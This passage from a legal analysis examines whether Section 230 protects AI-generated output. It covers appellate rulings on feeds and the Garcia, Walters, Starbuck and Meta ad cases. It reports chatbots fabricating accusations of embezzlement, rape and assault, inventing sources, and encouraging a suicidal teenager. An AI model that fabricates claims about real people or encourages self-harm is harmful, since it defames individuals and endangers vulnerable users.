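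The panel's reasons are still persuasive because they concern what Congress enacted, not whether early appeals would be useful. The ruling also doesn't affect the strongest cases, since a judge can still dismiss a suit at the start, which Nguyen did not question. A company can also ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Meta asked after the first ruling, was refused, and did not ask after the second. The panel did not decide whether Section 230 covers addictive features. *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 suits can proceed. They can proceed because the appeal was premature. Gonzalez Rogers, the trial judge, had told the parties that she was skeptical of some of the claims she let through and might return to Section 230 later.

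Meta had asked the Ninth Circuit in July for an emergency order to stop the states' trial, according to MediaPost's *Meta Petitions Court To Halt States' Addiction Lawsuit* (2026). Because of the decision, the panel denied the request as moot. Four states took the company to trial a week later, as Ruwitch reported in *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026).

### Design claims and the 2026 verdicts

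Plaintiffs who cannot persuade a court to follow *Anderson* have another way around Section 230, which is to allege that the company built a dangerous product. Such a design claim can succeed without the court deciding whether a feed is speech. The model is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash alleged that a Snapchat filter showing how fast a user was moving encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue because Snap had made the filter itself, and its duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with monitoring what users sent. The judges added that the parents could not have held Snap liable for publishing other users' videos of speeding, even if those videos had inspired the drivers.

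Most later disputes are about which side of that limit a feature falls on. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on each feature in her cases separately. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and inadequate age checks, for example, but not claims over the ranking algorithm. Courts have also disagreed about services that connect strangers. A federal judge in Oregon let a plaintiff sue Omegle, a video chat site, for matching minors with adults, because Omegle could have changed its matching system without reviewing anyone's messages. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a suit by a boy who had met adult men through a dating app. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Grindr* and, in the same year, *Estate of Bride v. Yolo*. In *Yolo*, the Ninth Circuit had allowed claims that an app broke its promise to unmask bullies but not claims that the app's design was dangerous.

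State attorneys general have done well with design claims. Courts in Massachusetts and Nevada ruled against Meta in suits accusing it of designing its services to hook young users. Two juries have gone further and returned verdicts against platforms. The state was the plaintiff in the New Mexico case, which produced the $375 million verdict. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health.

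Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff had become addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In *Patterson*, the judges thought the racist content had done the damage and that an addictive app full of cat videos would have hurt nobody. In an addiction case, harmless videos may be enough to cause the harm, so it is harder to say that the claim depends on what any user posted. But an empty feed would addict no one, which gives Meta an argument that an appeals court will have to take seriously. The court in *Lemmon* did not have to face that argument, because a driver could use the speed filter without seeing anyone else's post.

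The Supreme Court may decide the question. In August 2026, Meta asked it to review the Nevada ruling, arguing that both Section 230 and the First Amendment bar the state's claims, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). The petition, No. 26-185, appeared to still be pending in early December. If the Court grants it, the justices could interpret Section 230, which they avoided doing in *Gonzalez*. If they deny it, the Nevada case will continue.

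### What the judges say about Congress

If bills and speeches were pushing judges toward a narrower law, their opinions might show it, but the clearest references to Congress come from judges explaining why they ruled for a platform. When Judge Paul Diamond dismissed the *Anderson* suit in 2022, he wrote that the wisdom of the immunity was "properly taken up with Congress, not the courts," as quoted in the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Gonzalez* had taken the same view. Katzmann, who wanted a narrower reading in *Force*, also thought legislators should decide how much liability technology companies face for encouraging extremism.

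Judges who rule against platforms rely on the Congress that passed Section 230 in 1996. Matey ended his opinion in *Anderson* by writing that TikTok "cannot claim immunity that Congress did not provide." Nguyen cited the 1995 House bill and the conference report. Neither *Anderson* nor *California v. Meta* mentions any of the bills to change Section 230, although the sunset bill had been introduced eight months before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

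Politics may have influenced the opinions indirectly. Matey's account of the law's history relies repeatedly on articles by Adam Candeub, the FCC's general counsel and a veteran of the 2020 campaign against Section 230. Matey also cites several of Justice Thomas's separate writings. Judge Ho took a similarly narrow view of the law in his July 2026 dissent in *CCIA v. Paxton*, the case over the Texas filtering law. The campaign's legal arguments now circulate among judges, mostly in opinions that did not control the result. This doesn't show that Matey or Ho gave in to pressure, since judges appointed for their views about statutory text can find Candeub's arguments convincing without it.

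*Anderson* is the only federal appeals ruling that denied Section 230 protection to an algorithmic feed, and it relied on a Supreme Court decision that platforms had welcomed. The Fourth Circuit and New York's intermediate appeals court both had *Anderson* before them, during the same years of political hostility, and kept the broad reading of Section 230.

### What follows for text a model writes

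If *Anderson* is right, a company whose model writes a false accusation has almost no Section 230 argument. Under that decision, a feed of other people's videos counts as the platform's own speech, so a sentence that no other person wrote must count as well. The Third Circuit suggested an exception for search because a search returns other people's content. An AI company could point to that exception, since a chatbot, unlike the For You Page, responds to what a user types. The exception could help a company whose AI summary repeats what a forum user wrote about Holt, but not one whose chatbot invents the embezzlement story, because then there is no stored accusation for the user to find.

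The decisions that went the other way, *Force*, *M.P.* and the 2025 *Patterson* ruling, protect only the arranging and displaying of content that somebody else created. That clearly covers a search engine that ranks links, and probably a summary that strings together quotations. Those courts never considered a model that composes a new paragraph, and the newspaper comparison they relied on weakens the company's case, because a newspaper is responsible for what its own staff write. A judge could therefore follow the broad reading of Section 230 in every case about feeds and still refuse to apply it to a chatbot.

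The company also would not have the *Patterson* majority's guarantee that at least one protection always applies. That guarantee depends on the posts being lawful speech, which the First Amendment protects no matter whose speech it is. A provably false accusation of theft gets much less constitutional protection. If Holt can prove fault, the company could lose under both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

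Matey's approach would matter most for AI systems that pass on what they find. If Section 230 does not protect distributors, a company that learns its AI search tool is repeating the forum user's lie would be liable if it let the tool continue, just as the forum would be if it kept the post up. People like Holt would then have a reason to complain and companies a reason to act, but companies would also have the incentive to delete on demand that worried the *Zeran* court.

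*Lemmon* lets a plaintiff bring a design claim without settling who wrote the harmful content. Its main limit is that a company is not responsible for other users' posts. That limit rarely matters when the harmful messages come from the company's own model, so a design claim against a chatbot should be easier to sustain than one against a feed. The New York high court's ruling suggests that causation is another limit, since a stranger attacked by a chatbot user has a longer causal chain to prove than a user whom the chatbot harms directly.

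If a federal judge in the western states denies an AI company Section 230 protection, *California v. Meta* usually prevents the company from appealing until the case is over. Many cases settle before then, so trial judges, whose rulings bind no other court, may make most of the early law on chatbots.

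## Lawsuits over chatbot answers: Garcia, Walters and Starbuck

Trial judges have ruled in three prominent lawsuits over what a chatbot told its users. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* followed a teenager's suicide, while *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Starbuck v. Google* are defamation suits over wrongdoing that chatbots invented. None of the judges decided whether Section 230 protects the company, because none of the companies relied on the statute in seeking dismissal or judgment. Section 230 is a defense, and judges in civil cases normally decide only the arguments that the parties bring, so these rulings are not refusals to apply the law to chatbots.

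### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people chat with AI "Characters" that imitate fictional heroes, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023 and talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*. The conversations became romantic and sexual, and he withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. In February 2024 he told a Character that he could come home to her right away, and the reply encouraged him. He died by suicide moments later.

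His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, that hers was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. She claimed that the app was a defective product without adequate warnings, and that the defendants had been negligent, had deceived consumers, had unjustly profited from her son's fees and data, and had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google was a defendant because the founders had developed an earlier chatbot there, Google had supplied the startup's computing power, and in August 2024 it had licensed the startup's model and rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

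In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She dismissed only the emotional distress claim, partly because any outrageous conduct was aimed at Garcia's son and not at Garcia herself, and let the other claims proceed.

Conway's 49-page order never mentions Section 230. According to the order, the defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. TechEdt's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*, a news report on Character Technologies' motion, also noted that the company had not explicitly cited the statute. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm newsletter, describes Conway as having declined to resolve "defenses premised on treating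 the defendants as publishers," which sounds like Section 230, but the order has no such passage. The mistake is a little surprising because Quinn Emanuel was among the firms defending the case, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The newsletter's broader conclusion, that plaintiffs are bringing early chatbot suits on theories that do not depend on Section 230, does fit the order.

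The defendants argued that the app's users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes, and that holding the company liable would take that right away. They compared the case to failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," the company's lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote, as Courthouse News reported.

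Conway agreed that a company may assert its customers' rights, as a beer seller did in a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that barred young men from buying beer. But the defendants also had to show that the output of the chatbot's large language model (LLM) was speech, and she wrote that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She reasoned that video games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas, so the defendants, who had compared the chatbot to a video game, had to show that it resembled one in that respect. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in her *Moody* concurrence whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool.

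Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output is speech "at this stage." She did not rule that it isn't speech, so the defendants could argue the point again with evidence. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks she was plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the only sensible question was whose speech it was. Conway's doubt would not have helped the company under Section 230, because if nobody chose the words, the company cannot attribute them to another information content provider.

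The defendants did better on whether the app was a product, but not well enough to end the case. Florida's strict liability rules apply only to products, and courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. Conway distinguished the app from the ideas it conveys, as a Florida trial court had done in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver. That court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim was that the app distracted the driver. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the lack of a way for users to report problems or exclude indecent content.

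These design claims are like those that plaintiffs have brought against social media companies, and they raise the same difficulty. Goldman calls the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is weak for age checks, which a company can add without changing what its Characters write. It is stronger for another defect on Conway's list, the company's programming of its Characters with human mannerisms. Users encounter those mannerisms mostly as text, such as "Uhm" and "Heh," so a claim about them is close to a claim about content.

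Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court had excused platforms that offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs and knew from its own research that the technology was dangerous.

If Character Technologies had argued Section 230, its best facts would have been that anyone can create a custom Character by typing in a name, a description and a definition, and that Sewell wrote his own side of every conversation. But Garcia alleged that even custom Characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway had to accept that allegation as true on a motion to dismiss, so a judge in her position would probably have found the company at least partly responsible for the messages.

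No appeals court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. FIRE, a free speech organization, had argued against delaying an appeal, warning that early decisions about new technologies sometimes become accepted defaults for decades. Its example was *Zeran*, which it thinks courts got right. The motion did not raise Section 230, but that does not prove the company had given up the defense. Conway had ordered the defendants to file formal answers to the complaint by June 2025, and lawyers often list every available defense in an answer.

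### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 3, 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had just filed it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is one side's brief, but it draws on the chat logs and Riehl's sworn testimony.

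Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then started a new conversation and entered only a link to the document. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read it. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary anyway, describing a case about embezzlement from the foundation. After another try it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's, and later described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. When Riehl called the head of the foundation, she or he confirmed that the story was made up, and Riehl never published it. Walters sued in June 2023.

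The two conversations show how much Section 230 protection depends on who supplied the information. In the first, ChatGPT condensed a text that the foundation's lawyers had written, so OpenAI could have called the summary a digest of someone else's information. In the second, ChatGPT accused Walters of stealing without a document to work from. Riehl had not suggested that Walters stole anything, and the foundation's complaint was about somebody else. OpenAI would have had to attribute the accusation to another information content provider without being able to name one.

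OpenAI did not make that argument. In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the suit, and the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) gives no reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial when the undisputed facts settle it. The only statutes OpenAI cited were three provisions of Georgia law. It told Cason that although the technology was new, the outcome would be "the same if it involved a newspaper, book, or blog."

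Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, which Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes at length:

1. The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about errors, he knew from experience that it invented things, and the lawsuit was newer than its training data. Riehl himself did not believe it.
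2. Walters could not prove fault. He had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove knowing or reckless falsehood, and he had not rebutted an expert who called the company's efforts to prevent errors industry-leading.
3. He had no damages to recover. He had testified that the output did not harm him, and he had never asked for a retraction.

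Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public" that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Judge Cason replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, and that negligence law does not impose such liability.

The first ground depends heavily on who was reading. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint and knew the man it supposedly accused. An employer who asks ChatGPT about Anna Holt, the bookkeeper in the earlier examples, doesn't have that knowledge and may believe the answer. The ruling on fault affects more cases, since few plaintiffs can show that anyone at the company knew about a particular output before a user saw it. Before the decision, an AEI commentary had warned that if OpenAI's arguments prevailed, suing an AI company for defamation might become "a fool's errand,"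 especially for public figures. Goldman is more cautious about the precedent because he thinks the case was so weak, but he notes that if disclaimers always defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit has no future.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, had a stronger case on the points where Walters failed. His evidence that Google was at fault starts in December 2023, when he learned that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee who tried to help him resigned two months later, saying she had not succeeded. In July and August 2025 he sent Google two written notices, which reached its legal department. The false statements continued, according to *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025).

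The suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, all after the notices. They include accusations that Starbuck sexually assaulted several women, raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, joined the January 6 riot and shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the chatbots also invented sources. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

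On July 24, Judge Adams of Delaware's Superior Court rejected Google's three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026). Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, had not shown that anyone else received the statements, and had not alleged actual malice, meaning knowing or reckless falsehood. For purposes of the motion, Google did not raise Section 230 and was willing to assume that an AI output can be defamatory.

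Much of her reasoning depends on Delaware procedure, under which a complaint survives if recovery is reasonably conceivable, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. To show that others had received the statements, Starbuck relied partly on a chatbot's claim that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe its AI on this point and disbelieve it on everything else. Adams held that she could not assume, at this stage, that all of the AI's output was false. She also relied on his allegation that two people had approached him about accusations they had seen, and that one of them believed he had been at the Capitol riot.

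On actual malice, Starbuck alleged that a chatbot had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory is the weakest part of his case. A chatbot ordinarily has no record of its conversations with strangers and little information about how engineers trained it, so both the number and the confession may also be invented. The notices are much better evidence. If they listed these accusations, and the people responsible for the outputs read them and did nothing, Starbuck can argue that Google knew. Neither side had attached the notices, so Adams did not have them, and she assumed in Starbuck's favor that they might prove Google's knowledge.

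Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, including on which warnings Riehl had seen. Google asked her to consider its own disclaimers, but she declined because nothing before her showed what they said or which users saw them. On damages, she found that Starbuck's fear of attack was enough under both Delaware law and the Tennessee law that Google wanted her to apply.

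Claims Journal (2026) described Adams as having "punted" on the novel issues. She took no position on whether the claims are viable in what she called the "murky waters of defamation law in this context." She also did not decide what effect a disclaimer has when a plaintiff alleges intentional falsehood, or who at a company must know that an output is false when a whole team runs the system. Her opinion does not prevent Google from raising Section 230 later in the case.

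### Raine and Wolf River

Two other suits show that the pattern has limits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI designed it badly. According to news reports, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses in its answer that November, along with the argument that he had misused the product. Listing a defense in an answer keeps it available without requiring the judge to rule on it, so this is a much smaller step than a motion to dismiss based on the statute. Still, at least one leading AI company has claimed the protection for its chatbot. *Wolf River Electric v. Google* could produce a closer contest over Section 230. A Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was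 suing it. He had sued other companies in the solar business. The case is much like the example of the summary that distorts a newspaper report about Holt, and Google would have a more serious Section 230 argument than in *Starbuck* because its software was working from real web pages. A Munich court has already ruled on AI Overviews, but Section 230 does not apply in Germany. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot, and the two sides settled in August 2025. Benesch, a law firm that surveyed suits against Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that early AI defamation suits were struggling.

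### Why a company might leave the defense out

The companies have said little about why they did not raise Section 230 as a defense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. Gibson Dunn (2025), one of OpenAI's law firms in *Walters*, presented its defense as an application of basic tort and defamation law. Wilson Sonsini (2025), another of its firms, emphasized that OpenAI had won on several independent grounds. None of these statements explains why a lawyer would leave out an argument that might also have worked. Briefs seldom show which arguments a company considered and dropped, so any fuller account of the motives is inference.

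The record suggests that the lawyers' handling of Section 230 was deliberate. Wilson Sonsini represented Google in *Starbuck* as well, and AEI lists it among the defense firms in *Garcia*. The firm has long represented internet companies and would not have overlooked Section 230. But its view may have shaped all three cases, so they cannot be treated as three independent judgments about the defense.

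Most scholars already doubt that Section 230 covers text a model composes, and the facts of these cases gave the companies little help. ChatGPT had no source for the accusation against Walters, and Starbuck alleges that the sources Google's AI cited were fake. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* argued that nobody could check outputs in real time without losing a core benefit of the technology, "generating never-before-seen content in seconds." That argument helped OpenAI on negligence, but it would have made it harder to argue that the content came from somebody else.

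Defendants often plead doubtful defenses in the alternative, so a weak fit alone would not usually stop them from raising Section 230. By leaving it out, Google also gave up one way of ending *Starbuck* at the start. The omission suggests that its lawyers saw either very little chance of success or some disadvantage in trying.

Fighting *Starbuck* could lead to a ruling that Google is the author of its model's output. Google has more to lose from such a ruling than a company that makes only chatbots, because its search engine depends on Section 230 and now puts AI summaries above its links. A defendant in that position would rather test the law on a faithful summary of a web page than on 22 invented accusations that continued after two warnings. A ruling in *Starbuck* would carry less weight than *Zeran*, FIRE's example, because *Starbuck* is before a trial judge and *Zeran* was an appeals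 court decision. But where no appeals court has ruled, judges tend to look at whatever trial rulings exist.

OpenAI did not need Section 230 in *Walters* because it had better grounds for its defense. The plaintiff admitted he was not harmed, and the person who read the output had not believed it. The court also credited OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, which a Section 230 dismissal would not have done. OpenAI can cite that ruling wherever the statute turns out not to apply. This reason explains *Walters* well but *Starbuck* less well, since Google's other arguments all failed.

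If a company claims that its chatbot's words are its own protected speech, it weakens its argument that somebody else provided them. Goldman infers that the defendants in *Garcia* relied on the rights of listeners partly to avoid saying whether they were publishing anything, which left them free to deny being publishers in other cases. He based this on Conway's account and had not checked the briefs. He was writing about claims such as defamation, but avoiding the question would also preserve a Section 230 argument. He thinks the approach gave up some of the strongest First Amendment arguments and confused the judge about who was speaking.

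Lawyers for AI companies also know that legislators read about their cases. In its motion, Character Technologies suggested that the plaintiffs were trying to prompt legislation, according to TechEdt. The company did not invoke Section 230, but its First Amendment defense still drew political criticism. In September 2025, Garcia told Hawley's subcommittee that companies would keep using the First Amendment "as a shield." She asked Congress to preserve state product liability law and to rule out that defense for the sexual exploitation of children. Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act the same month. If the company had argued that Section 230, a 1996 law about other people's posts, protected what its chatbot wrote to a 14-year-old, it would have given Hawley a stronger example for his 2023 bill.

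This last motive is plausible, but no company has acknowledged it, and the timing in *Raine* counts against it. Adam Raine's father testified at the same hearing as Garcia, and two months later OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses to his family's suit.

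## AI-written advertisements: Bouck and Suddeth v. Meta

Unlike the chatbot companies, Meta sought dismissal under Section 230 when investors and financial advisers sued it over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for the Northern District of California therefore had to decide whether the law protects content that a company's AI helped to write. He ruled on two of the suits on March 24, 2026. He rejected the defense in *Bouck v. Meta* because the investors alleged that Meta's generative AI had produced part of the ads, and accepted it in *Suddeth v. Meta* because the advisers complained only that Meta had spread ads made by others. The two cases had the same judge, ruling date, defendant and type of fraud, so they show the effect of generated content more clearly than any other rulings so far.

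### The fraud and the advertising tools

In a pump-and-dump scheme, fraudsters who hold a cheap stock persuade others to buy it and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. The stock in *Bouck* was China Liberal Education Holdings, which traded on Nasdaq as CLEU. The public knew of 29 million shares, but according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) filed by the investors' law firm, Morris Kandinov, the company secretly issued another 240 million to the fraudsters in December 2024.

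Ads on Facebook and Instagram then showed celebrities and well-known analysts offering places in investment groups. People who clicked landed in WhatsApp group chats, also owned by Meta, where fake advisers told them to buy CLEU. The advisers predicted returns of up to 380 percent within a month and offered to cover most of any loss. The price rose from $5.32 on January 21, 2025, to $7.90 on January 29. The next day the market learned of the hidden shares, and the price fell to 15 cents. Joshua Bouck, a Los Angeles County fire captain who saw the ads on Instagram while fighting that month's wildfires, lost more than $865,000. The investors estimate their total losses at more than $300 million. Federal prosecutors indicted seven people and won more than $200 million in forfeiture, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

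One ad appeared to show Savita Subramanian, Bank of America's head of US equity strategy, promoting a group that promised daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The investors alleged that the fraudsters ran at least 86 variations of ads featuring her and made them with three of Meta's tools, which Seeborg described in the part of his ruling reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*:

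- Flexible Format chooses which of the advertiser's images to show, and in what layout.
- Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's pictures, text and audio in new ways for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to change the ad itself. It can write new versions of the text for different audiences, alter the background of a picture, or add a button that leads to a WhatsApp group.

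### Why the defense failed in Bouck

The ads were unlawful because they contained false statements, so under the material contribution test Seeborg had to decide whether Meta had helped make those statements. He held that the investors had adequately alleged that it had, because they claimed Meta was "literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text" in the ads.

Seeborg illustrated the point with an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative that he wanted an ad asking people if they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns." The tool produced ads with that line, but it also produced ads with language the journalist had not written, offering people "living paycheck to paycheck" a steady weekly income "with our proven system." Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have come up with such language "without the inspiration from the scammers,"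 but concluded that it was "still the creation of Meta."

Meta argued that its tools were neutral because they only offered advertisers a menu of options. *Carafano* was a natural precedent for that argument, because the dating site in that case had written the possible answers and a prankster had picked them. Seeborg distinguished the case. As the law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), he read the law as allowing a service to "structure the information provided by users" but not "to create the information itself." The dating site's answers became false only when somebody chose them for the wrong person, whereas Advantage+ Creative, if the investors were right, supplied false statements of its own.

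Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision by Judge P. Casey Pitts of the same court. Scammers had used the name and face of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, to advertise fake cryptocurrency investments. A California state court dismissed his suit in 2022, mainly under Section 230. He amended it, Meta moved it to federal court, and Pitts let part of it continue. Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* calls that result "surprising and troubling." Forrest alleged that Meta's tools mixed and matched what advertisers uploaded and used generative AI to favor the versions that people were likely to interact with. Pitts found a factual dispute about Meta's role in deciding how the finished ads looked.

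*Bouck* went further than *Forrest* because the investors alleged that Meta's software had written some of the words in the ads. Seeborg thought this made their case stronger, and he was probably right. Rearranging a scammer's own pictures and sentences makes an ad more effective but doesn't change the lie, so it is close to the ordinary editing that *Roommates.com* protects. Writing an additional false sentence fits the material contribution test much better, which gives *Bouck* a firmer basis than *Forrest*.

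Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers what a model repeats word for word from a user or a source, but not anything new it adds. Under that reading, in the example of the fake news story that a user requests about Anna Holt, the bookkeeper, Section 230 would not stop her from suing the company over the amounts, dates and quotations the model made up.

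Seeborg also had to decide whether Meta could have known about the fraud, since aiding and abetting requires knowledge. He called the ads "facially ridiculous" and thought a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent because they had passed its review process. Meta answered that software does most of the reviewing, but Seeborg rejected this because Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet objects that a company that reviewed nothing would have known nothing, so this penalizes automated review, which is close to the incentive that Congress wanted to remove after *Stratton Oakmont*. She also asks how anyone could reasonably have relied on ads so obviously false.

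Seeborg had another basis for finding knowledge, which avoids the problem with review. He wrote that Meta may have learned of the fraud as soon as a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns. But software received that request too. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved more careful treatment. Any plaintiff who sues over AI output under a law that requires knowledge will face the same question.

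### Why the defense succeeded in Suddeth

Scammers used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, along with invented quotations, to promote Pheton Holdings, a Chinese healthcare company whose shares lost about 90 percent of their value within minutes in July 2025. Suddeth and other financial professionals sued Meta on behalf of people whose identities the scammers had used. The plaintiffs stated in their complaint that the scammers "uploaded creative assets" and that Meta's systems delivered the ads to the users most likely to respond. They argued that Meta had developed the content by making it more visible.

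In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg called this theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation." As a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit, he had to follow *Dyroff*, the heroin case, and *Grindr*, in which the appeals court protected features that help users communicate and work the same way for any content. He reasoned that the "core illegality" was the decision to use the advisers' likenesses and fake their endorsements, a decision the scammers alone had made.

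The advisers also tried to get around Section 230 through its exception for intellectual property law, but the Ninth Circuit reads that exception to cover only established federal rights, such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. Their claims under state laws that protect a person's name and likeness therefore did not qualify, and neither did their federal claim of false endorsement. They also sued for breach of contract, but Seeborg rejected those claims in both cases because Meta only states in its terms of service that it "aim[s]" to protect users from fraud, whereas Yahoo had made Cecilia Barnes a specific promise.

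| | *Bouck v. Meta* | *Suddeth v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Investors who bought the stock | Financial professionals whom the scammers impersonated |
| What Meta allegedly did | Generated text and images for the ads | Targeted and promoted ads that the scammers uploaded |
| Source of the unlawful content, as alleged | Partly Meta | The scammers alone |
| Main precedents | *Roommates.com*, *Forrest* | *Dyroff*, *Grindr* |
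| Section 230 ruling, March 24, 2026 | Defense rejected at this stage | Defense accepted for most claims |
| Next step | Dismissal in June under securities law | Amended complaint, argued in August |

The table compares what the two complaints alleged, and the underlying facts may have differed less. Both groups of scammers bought ads through Meta's Ads Manager, and nobody had yet gathered evidence about which tools either group used. *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by law professor Seth Oranburg, says the rulings draw a technical line that protects targeting an audience but not transforming or generating the ad. That line is fairly clear, but at this stage it favors plaintiffs who can make plausible allegations about software they cannot inspect.

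Seeborg gave the advisers 21 days to amend their complaint, and *Bouck* showed what they could allege if they had grounds for it. The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reported that they instead dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had taken place only inside WhatsApp groups. Meta called the concession "fatal," since users had plainly written the messages there. At a hearing on August 6, Seeborg described Meta's arguments as "very compelling," according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. He does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December.

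### How the winning argument lost the case

On June 11, less than three months after the *Bouck* investors' victory, Seeborg dismissed their suit. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) applies the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA), a statute unrelated to the internet. In 1995 Congress made it harder to bring class actions for securities fraud under federal law. Plaintiffs' lawyers responded by suing under state law, so Congress passed SLUSA in 1998. It bars large class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation "in connection with the purchase or sale" of certain securities, including CLEU shares.

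Meta's new motion relied on the theory that had succeeded for the investors. If its AI had helped to write the ads, Meta argued, the investors were suing over Meta's own false statements, which had led them to buy stock, and SLUSA covers that kind of suit. The investors answered that the ads never mentioned CLEU and had only drawn them into the chat groups. Seeborg held that a false statement need not name a stock, as long as it made a significant difference to the decision to buy. The investors themselves said they would not have joined the groups or bought the shares without the fake endorsements. He added that they could not "have it both ways," because if the ads had not mattered to their purchases, their claims would fail anyway.

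Goldman calls this pattern the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo." Plaintiffs get past Section 230 and then lose because of the argument that got them past it. In *Bouck*, the investors had to argue that the ads were partly Meta's to defeat Section 230, and that made SLUSA apply. How often the same thing will happen with AI output depends on the claim. Holt would not have this problem in a defamation suit, because showing that the company's model composed the accusation helps her on Section 230 and doesn't hurt the rest of her case.

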